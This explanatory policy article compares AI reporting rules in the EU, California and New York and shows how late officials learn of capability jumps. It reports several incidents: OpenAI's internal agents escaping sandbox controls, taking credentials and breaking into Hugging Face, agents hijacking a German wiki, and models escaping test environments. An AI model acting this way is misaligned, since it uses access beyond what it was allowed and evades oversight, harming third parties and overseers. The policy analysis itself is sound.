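# AI reporting deadlines and the speed of AI capability jumps

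## What has to happen before a government learns of a new AI capability?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California and New York require them to tell officials about dangers from their models. Officials have few other ways to find out, because a new model starts as files on the developer's computers, and outsiders have nothing to examine until the company releases it or talks about it.

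A capability is anything a model can do, from translating a letter to finding an unknown flaw in a web browser. A capability jump is a gain that is large compared with the recent trend over the same period. After a jump, the developer measures the new capability, and staff start using the model inside the company. The company then decides what to report, and officials have to receive the report, understand it and act. Each step takes time, and the law sets time limits for only some of them.

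### From the training run to the report

Training a frontier model can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Developers save copies of the model along the way, called snapshots, and a later snapshot may be able to do something that an earlier one could not. After the main run ends, the company can keep training the model, connect it to new tools, or let it compute for longer on each problem, and any of these can bring out an ability that nobody had seen before. A capability therefore often has no clear start date, which makes it hard to work out how late a government learned of it.

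Someone then has to test for the capability. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing what unreleased models could do in cryptography. The weaknesses are mathematical and had always been there. A developer that skipped such tests could have had a model with the same ability without knowing it.

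Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, gives dates for some of the steps between training and public disclosure. (A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.) Early signs during training suggested the model would be very strong, so Anthropic kept the first usable version from most staff for 24 hours while a small team ran about a dozen quick safety assessments. It had not done this with earlier models. Anthropic opened the model for internal use on 24 February 2026 and published the card 42 days later, on 7 April.

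Those 42 days only approximate the time between the capability appearing and a government learning of it. The capability existed before 24 February, since signs of it had appeared in training. Some officials also knew of it before 7 April, because government organisations were among the outside groups that tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment.

Anthropic's internal use of the model also served as a test. The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic noticed only once staff were using the model under monitoring. A company can therefore test a model in good faith and still not know something important about it weeks later.

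Once the developer knows about a capability, it has to decide what to tell the government, and the law leaves a lot open. Developers must send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with its AI Act, must describe how they have used a model, including in building and testing other models. But neither set of rules specifies what information about internally used models a company has to give, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Two companies could therefore follow the same rules and submit very different documents.

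Charnock and colleagues say a useful report would include details such as a model's scores on public tests of AI research skill, how long it works without human steering, or how far it has pulled ahead of the company's public models in a field like hacking. They also say companies might hesitate to report because revealing a shift of computing power towards internal use could tip off competitors, and admitting that a model works with little supervision could attract regulators. Companies therefore have strong reason to be vague about the details that would best reveal a jump in capability.

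### From the report to a response

A developer's report can fail to reach the right agency. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may pass developers' reports on to the federal government. They are not required to, so a federal agency with the relevant expertise might hear late or not at all.

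Expertise is also scarce. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. This is one journalist's assessment, but if it is roughly right, a technical finding sent to most other agencies would wait there until someone forwarded it.

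The cryptography case is the best recent example of these last steps. By VandeHei's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer of 2026. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA warned the public on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use (quoted in PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

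Between two and a half and five and a half months passed from the summer to 2 December. That time should not all be counted as delay, because officials were already acting in private, and the early talks may have concerned general progress more than the particular weaknesses that the companies later announced. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported those weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot work out how long the government waited to hear about them because the companies are withholding the exact discovery dates for security reasons.

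After a warning, the weakness still has to be fixed. The two companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027. American and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as the general target, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), and adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. When the response takes years, a delay of a few months before the government learns of the capability matters more than it seems to.

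### Information lag, windows and triggers

The information lag is the time from a capability first existing to the responsible officials knowing of it. It is a sum:

information lag = time until the developer measures the capability + time until the company decides to report it + time until the report arrives + time until officials understand it

Internal use is not counted as a separate delay because it overlaps with the other stages. Once officials learn of the capability, responding to it takes more time.

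Legal deadlines usually cover part of the time between a new capability emerging and the government learning of it. A deadline has a trigger, which is the event that starts the clock, and a reporting window, which is the longest time allowed between that event and the report. The trigger often matters more than the window, although people tend to argue about the window.

Suppose a lease requires a tenant to report any water leak within two days of noticing it. A pipe behind the kitchen wall starts to drip in January, but no stain appears until April. The tenant phones the landlord the next morning, which meets the deadline, but the landlord still learns of the leak three months after it began. Shortening the deadline to one hour would have alerted the landlord less than a day sooner. Changing what triggers a report would have helped far more. If the lease had required the tenant to send in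 a water-meter reading every month, the leak would have shown up by February.

AI rules have windows as short as 24 hours, for imminent danger to life, and as long as a quarter of a year, for routine summaries. Their triggers differ just as much. Four kinds of channel carry most of the information:

- A scheduled filing is a report due on fixed dates, whatever has happened in the meantime.
- A threshold notice falls due when a measurable quantity, typically the computing power spent on training a model, passes a set level.
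- An incident report falls due within hours or days of a harmful or dangerous event, or of the developer's learning about it.
- Testing around release gives officials, or evaluators working with them, access to a model shortly before or after it goes on the market.

The talks that VandeHei describes appear to fall outside all four. They were informal, and they worked because the companies chose to start talking.

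When models improve slowly, a lag of several months hides only a small change. Chan and colleagues think AI could take over so much of AI research that years of advances would fit into months or less. The same lag could then hide advances that used to take years.

### Why internal use matters

Internal use, which lawyers and policy researchers mostly call internal deployment, is a developer's use of a model inside the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that it can be a stage before release or a permanent arrangement, so a developer may use a model for years without ever releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. OpenAI seems to have kept GPT-5.5 in-house for a while too, and Anthropic seems to have done the same with two versions of Claude Opus, 4.6 and 4.7.

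When a company releases a model, customers complain about it or praise it, researchers test it, journalists write about it, and rivals analyze it. A regulator who received no report would still learn a good deal from the news. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of these signals, and that outsiders learn about it only when the company decides to share information.

"None" is slightly too strong. Employees can blow the whistle, as Kwon and Casper discuss, and sometimes an internal system's actions reveal it to outsiders. In July 2026, internal agents at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. But such incidents are a poor substitute for a notice, and the general point still holds.

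The lack of disclosure before release is more serious for two reasons. First, staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public product and more access, including to the company's code and the systems that launch training runs. The model officials see at release may therefore be more restricted than the one the company has been using. Second, one of the main internal uses is building the next model. Chan and colleagues warn that because companies use new systems internally first, they could automate a large part of AI research without anyone outside noticing.

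### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper reviewed the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a US Senate bill, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance criteria and information asymmetry.

When a rule's scope is ambiguous, a developer can be unsure, or can dispute, whether it covers a model used only inside the company. The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to cover internal use. For general-purpose models, however, the Act's scope clause refers only to placing them on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that guide its interpretation), a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper expect most internally used models to be covered this way. Pistillo,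 who reviews the arguments on both sides, considers the question still open and says the answer depends largely on how broadly the Act's exemptions for research and development apply.

The two state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". By contrast, the Senate bill's ban on non-compliant deployment takes effect only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

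Static compliance criteria suit products that come out in versions, but a model in internal use can change every week as staff retrain it on company code, connect it to other systems or split it into variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company has no duty to report the change, because each adjustment was too small to count under criteria that the company wrote itself. The next quarterly summary will describe the system at only one moment, while the system keeps changing. The EU Code handles this better in principle, since it ties reassessment to material changes in a model rather than to the calendar, but the developer still judges which changes are material.

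Information asymmetry is the hardest of the three to solve because it is circular. An agency can't demand documents until it establishes that a company's model falls under the law, but the facts it needs to establish this, such as the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, are in those documents. New York partly addresses the problem by making large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they are running. In the EU, the detailed Model Report on capabilities and risks is due when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them.

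Kwon and Casper contrast this with other industries. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, so their work shows where a developer may stay silent, but not how often developers do. Some developers disclose more than they must. Anthropic, for example, published more than 200 pages on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public.

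## How old is the information in scheduled filings and threshold notices?

Officials who rely on scheduled filings learn about a new capability only at the next filing date. A threshold notice can reach them before the model has any remarkable capabilities.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required scheduled filings since 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires a threshold notice, and the Code of Practice requires two more documents from companies that signed it. In the last column of the table, we assume that something new happens at a random moment and that the developer can write a report instantly.

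| Duty | Who files | Who receives it | Deadline | Wait before officials hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: summary of internal-use risk assessments | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | 6.5 weeks on average and 13 at most, on the three-month schedule |
| New York: the same summary, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | 6.5 weeks on average and 13 at most, on the three-month schedule |
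| EU AI Act: Article 52 notice | Any company whose model meets the threshold or is going to | European Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks | Can arrive before the capability |
| EU Code: safety framework | Signatories | AI Office | Ready within four weeks of the notice and two weeks before the model goes on the market; sent within five business days | Mostly describes procedures, so no wait applies |
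| EU Code: Model Report update | Signatories, for their most capable models on the market | AI Office | At least every six months, with three exceptions | 13 weeks on average and 26 at most, unless a material change brings the update forward |

### How long news waits for a fixed date

If filings are T weeks apart and an event is equally likely to fall on any day between them, the time from the event to the next filing ranges from zero to T weeks and averages T/2. Quarterly filings are thirteen weeks apart, so the average delay is six and a half weeks and the longest is thirteen.

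Reports also take time to prepare. Staff have to stop collecting facts at some point, draft the document and get managers and lawyers to approve it. Call that preparation time p. Anything that happens after the cut-off has to wait for the next report, so:

average delay = T/2 + p

longest delay = T + p

If a quarterly filing takes two weeks to prepare, a figure chosen only for illustration, the average delay is eight and a half weeks and the longest is fifteen. An official who opens the latest summary on a random day also reads a description that is, on average, eight and a half weeks old.

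The age of the information in a scheduled filing can depend heavily on when a company opens a model to its staff. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview for internal use on 24 February 2026 and published its system card 42 days later. Its filing dates in California are not public. If it files at the end of each calendar quarter, a summary sent on 31 March could have covered the model after 35 days, a week before the public card. Had Anthropic opened the model on 1 April instead, the next filing would have come 90 days later, on 30 June. If the card had again followed after 42 days, it would have been public about seven weeks before the state received its summary.

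### Does California require an assessment at all?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such models is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their frontier models internally, according to the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

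Read literally, the word "any" means that a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise and could lawfully send nothing. ARI, an advocacy group, supports something close to this reading in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that the law would not stop a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing to assess these risks because it thinks them unimportant. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, instead describes a duty to send the state an assessment periodically.

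Outside the quarterly clause, SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use. If the framework promises assessments, the company has to carry them out, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard or frequency for them. The literal reading of the quarterly clause is correct but gives a misleading picture of the whole law, because a duty to assess does exist, on terms the company largely writes for itself.

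Those terms affect how old the information is. Suppose a framework calls for one internal-use assessment a year, which the company finishes just before a filing date. The company can file on time every quarter, but three out of four filings will have no new assessment to summarise. A capability that appeared at a random moment would wait 26 weeks on average for the next assessment, four times the average wait for a quarterly filing. Monthly filing would barely help. The company could also rewrite its framework to promise less, and it would have 30 days to publish the change and its reasons.

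A developer can also replace the three-month filing interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. The office has no express power to refuse, although the state could presumably argue in court that a very long interval was unreasonable.

The summaries also cover only some capabilities. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. A leap in mathematics or AI research would enter a summary only if the company linked it to one of these. People who knew of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI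 found might do great damage, but an attack that people direct doesn't obviously fit a category that requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

### What have companies filed in California?

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so on the default schedule each large developer should have sent about three summaries by now. There is no public evidence on whether they have. Cal OES's portal page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what to submit but gives no figures on what has arrived.

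The secrecy is deliberate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Incident reports are also exempt, as the news outlet CalMatters (2025) reported, but legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with redactions. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about incidents every year, but it has no duty to do the same for the summaries.

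Other agencies may not see the summaries either. The clause that lets the state forward reports to the federal government covers incident and whistleblower reports but not the quarterly summaries. A summary describing a striking new capability could therefore reach an emergency-management agency on time, but the agency would have no clear authority to pass it on.

This fits poorly with one of the law's main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, but lawmakers can't learn much from evidence they never see. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for stronger rules, including independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and more transparency about the use of AI to automate AI research. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*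 (Governor of California, 2026), justifies the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

### New York's copy

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, treats the summary requirement as matching California's. The wording is nearly identical, but two differences in the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, could make New York's summaries more useful.

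A developer needs the office's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, so a federal agency with the right expertise could receive one if someone in New York recognised its importance.

New York's office can also write rules, which Cooley notes could add reporting requirements. For instance, it could require the date of each assessment, which would at least show readers how old the contents were. The filings haven't started, so it isn't known whether the office will add any such requirement. Penalties are modest in both states. New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's are up to $1 million for each violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under either law.

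Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal filing that never began

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that train very large models or own very large computing clusters. The threshold for models was 10^26 operations, the same number that California and New York later used. The reports would have covered companies' current activities and their plans for the following six months. The bureau could then have asked about security measures and the results of safety tests.

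Because of the look-ahead, a training run that a company had planned six months in advance would have appeared in a quarterly filing roughly three months or more before it began. Officials could have used that time to prepare questions or line up testers.

The proposal depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never made the rule final. As of December 2026, frontier developers appear to have no federal duty to file regular reports about their models' capabilities or risks. The law firm Cooley described the states in 2026 as regulating "in the absence of federal legislation", and in November 2026 Governor Newsom of California was still calling the federal approach voluntary. Newsom is a political opponent of the president and has reason to stress the contrast, but Cooley has no such motive. Federal officials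 depend on what companies volunteer and what states forward.

### A notice that can arrive before the capability

The EU's threshold notice has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a quarterly summary. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has them. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met".

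The second trigger makes the notice early. A company has to arrange computing power before a large training run, so it will often know from the start that the model will exceed the threshold. If it knows on the first day of a three-month run, the low end for a frontier model, it must notify the Commission by the end of the second week, eleven weeks before training finishes. Officials would then know about the model before it acquired any abilities that emerge late in training.

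They would know very little about the model, though. The notice has to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, and an estimate of computing power may be enough for that. It can't include test results for abilities the model doesn't have yet. Article 52 also doesn't provide for a second notice if the finished model turns out to be far stronger than expected, or if further training makes it so.

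Size is also a weak guide to which models deserve attention. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. A notice about a model with a jump in capability would look much like a notice about one that only used a lot of computing power.

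A company can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but the Commission can reject those arguments. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To do so, it first has to find out that the model exists, which is difficult when a company uses the model only internally.

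### The framework and the six-month update

The Article 52 notice starts another deadline for companies that signed the Code. They must finalise a safety and security framework within four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must then deliver it to the AI Office within five business days. A company that uses all the available time will deliver its framework about seven weeks after learning that the model would cross the threshold. If it learns this at the start of a three-month training run, the framework will arrive about six weeks before the run ends.

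Most of the framework describes procedures, such as when the company runs tests and what safeguards it would add at each level of risk. It must also include a forecast, which is the closest thing to advance warning of a capability jump in any filing now in force. For each risk that the company tracks in tiers of capability, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

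A forecast also goes out of date. Signatories must reassess their framework every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. Without an earlier review, the AI Office could be relying on a year-old forecast. The office also needs staff to read it. When the Code came out, the chairs urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and worried that nobody had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development.

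Model Reports contain much more about particular models. After the first report, a signatory must provide an update at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. By the earlier arithmetic, an event at a random time would go unreported for 13 weeks on average and 26 at most. The AI Office can allow a further delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith and receives an interim report. That would raise the maximum to about 29 weeks, not counting preparation time.

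In many cases updates should come sooner, because signatories must also update the report when they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. Such changes can include new training, new tools or more computing power per task. If a company makes such a change deliberately and offers it to customers, it must finish the update before customers get the change. If it discovers the change later, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which has no fixed length. The six-month date mostly matters for changes that a company considers immaterial or is slow to write up.

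A company can skip the six-monthly update in three cases. It can do so if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model. The exception for unchanged models depends in practice on what the company knows. If a model has had a dangerous ability all along and nobody has tested for it, the company could conclude in good faith that nothing has changed and send no update.

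The six-monthly duty also excludes any model that a company keeps for internal use. Officials may still get a hint of one from the report on a public model. That report must describe, at a high level, how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ in capability. This description could be the AI Office's earliest written account of an unreleased model, and it might be only a paragraph long.

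## Would a capability jump start an incident-reporting deadline?

A capability jump would almost certainly not start an incident-reporting deadline. Incident reports have the shortest legal deadlines, from 24 hours to 15 days, but these deadlines start only when something has gone wrong. If a new model is suddenly far more capable but has harmed nobody, its developer has no incident to report.

### How long developers have, and what starts the clock

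California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and New York does too from January 2027. The EU requires them to report "serious incidents". The EU deadlines in the table apply to companies that signed the Code of Practice.

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
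| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California and New York | The developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
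| EU Code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | The same, for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

California counts its 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The reporting section doesn't specify whether a company discovers an incident when an engineer notices something odd or when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition, which could be weeks later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, describes several steps between those two moments. Staff assess a possible incident, investigate its cause, scope and impact, and analyse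 whether any law requires a report. OpenAI promises to meet the deadlines, but its description of the procedure doesn't identify which step starts the 15 days.

New York's final text, as reproduced by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, leaves less room for delay. A developer has 72 hours "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or 72 hours from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because of the second trigger, a company can't easily delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion. The text doesn't specify which trigger governs when the belief comes days before the determination, so a company could argue for the later one. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would make the reasonable-belief trigger almost pointless.

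A company that alerts the police within 24 hours must still report to the New York office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Under the EU Code, the reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an event, which may be some time after it learns of the event itself. If a cyberattack shuts down a port in March and the company learns in May that the attackers used its model, the two-day deadline starts in May. The company can't wait for proof, because the deadlines also apply when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

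Companies that haven't signed the Code don't have a fixed number of days to report a serious incident. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to report it "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

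### What the first report leaves out

A prompt incident report may still tell officials little about what a model can do. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The EU Code calls for more information, but in stages. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its role, and what the company has done or recommends. At this stage, the company can leave out its analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. It can also leave out any related pattern in its monitoring data, such as a run of near misses. Officials would probably learn the most about a new capability from these two items.

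While an incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, adding missing information as it becomes available. The complete report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks.

Suppose a company learns on day 0 that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and it resolves the incident on day 40. The first report is due by day 5 and an update by day 33. The complete analysis is not due until day 100, a longer wait than the one between quarterly filings in California.

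### Testing the definitions against a pure capability gain

A capability jump can happen without an accident. For example, a developer might test a new model on computer networks sealed off from the internet and find that it can break into well-defended networks that no earlier model could enter. In this case, nobody has stolen the model, it has followed its instructions, and no one has been hurt.

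Counsel Stack also reproduces California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's is the same, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* sets out. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
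- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Stolen weights, a materialised risk and a loss of control count as incidents only if they cause harm, and the new model has caused none. Deception counts even without harm, but the new model hasn't deceived anyone. The jump therefore isn't an incident in either state.

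The 24-hour rule also requires an incident first, because it applies when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk to life. Read literally, the rule would impose no duty until one of the four events had happened, even if a company believed a new ability put lives in immediate danger.

The new hacking skill might well count as a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, whose definition includes the risk of a model carrying out a sufficiently damaging cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But companies report a catastrophic risk that hasn't yet caused harm in the quarterly summary of their assessments. The shorter incident-reporting deadline would start only after the harm occurred.

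According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, committee amendments would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded set capability thresholds. According to a later Assembly analysis, further amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The enacted incident rules contain no capability threshold.

A duty to report capability jumps could use thresholds that companies already have. OpenAI's framework sorts hacking ability into three tiers. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The company uses these tiers to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to deploy it. Reaching a higher tier is not in itself a critical safety incident.

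The borderline cases involve deception. If the new model hid its hacking ability from staff during ordinary work, the developer might have to report the deception. But SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or specify how much extra risk is material. The 15 days would start only once the developer discovered the deception.

### Does the EU definition reach any further?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes it. The harms are:

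- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition is wider than California's in that it covers infringements of rights, which can occur without physical damage. It still requires a consequence, and the model in the example has caused none outside its test.

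The Code sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which aren't among the Act's four harms. These breaches cover cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. If intruders copied some files without seriously harming anyone's property, a company might argue that no serious incident had occurred, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict. The example doesn't raise this problem, since the model attacked only networks that its developer had built for the purpose.

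The Code's rule on suspicion doesn't cover the example either. A company must report when it suspects that its model caused harm that has already happened, but not when it only suspects that a new ability will cause harm later.

The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no deadline of their own. Companies include data on them when they report a related serious incident, so a company with many near misses but no serious incident would have nothing to send under these rules. A successful test in a sealed environment would probably not count as a near miss anyway.

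The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a real example of this gap. The companies have not described any resulting attack, injury or loss of control. On those facts, the discovery would not have started any of the deadlines in the table, but the companies still told the federal government.

Companies sometimes report events that may not qualify. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, according to *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* from the technology news site TNW. Nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, and TNW noted that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious deadline. OpenAI had said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. TNW's *OpenAI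 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company had signed the EU Code, but acknowledges that the episode fits none of the Code's categories cleanly.

The Commission wouldn't disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly. The report also concerned misbehaviour, and a company would have even less reason to file one about a model that gained a new skill and behaved well.

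### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

In July 2026, as mentioned earlier, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The most detailed dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May:** an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. It made some repairs and resumed its tests.
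- **10 July:** the agents obtained working Hugging Face credentials.
- **11 July:** the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in publicly.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced its involvement. It had also notified Hugging Face by this point.

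Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face therefore learned of the attack before it learned who was responsible.

It isn't clear when officials were told. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's report gave no date. Any official who followed the news could have known of the break-in by 16 July and of OpenAI's role by 21 July. By 21 July, eleven days had passed since the agents obtained the credentials, and about eight weeks since the first signs in late May.

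The next table shows when a report would have been due if each set of rules had covered the event and New York's had already been in force. Deadlines in the middle column run from when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, and those in the last column run from when it opened its security incident.

| Rules | Due if the clock started on 20 July | Due if the clock started on 5 July |
|---|---|---|
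| California, 15 days | 4 August | 20 July |
| EU Code, 5 days for a serious breach | 25 July | 10 July |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 8 July |

OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, before any of the dates in the middle column, so shorter reporting windows would have helped officials almost not at all. Starting the clock earlier might have helped them a lot, because a report on 8 July would have reached them two days before the agents had the credentials.

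That report might not have been very informative. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. They could have described an outage and a set of repairs without realising that their agents were repeatedly getting around the company's controls.

### Why California didn't count it

California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An office spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither said which part of the definition the break-in failed to meet.

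KQED offers two explanations: the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The lack of such harm does rule out three of the four kinds of incident.

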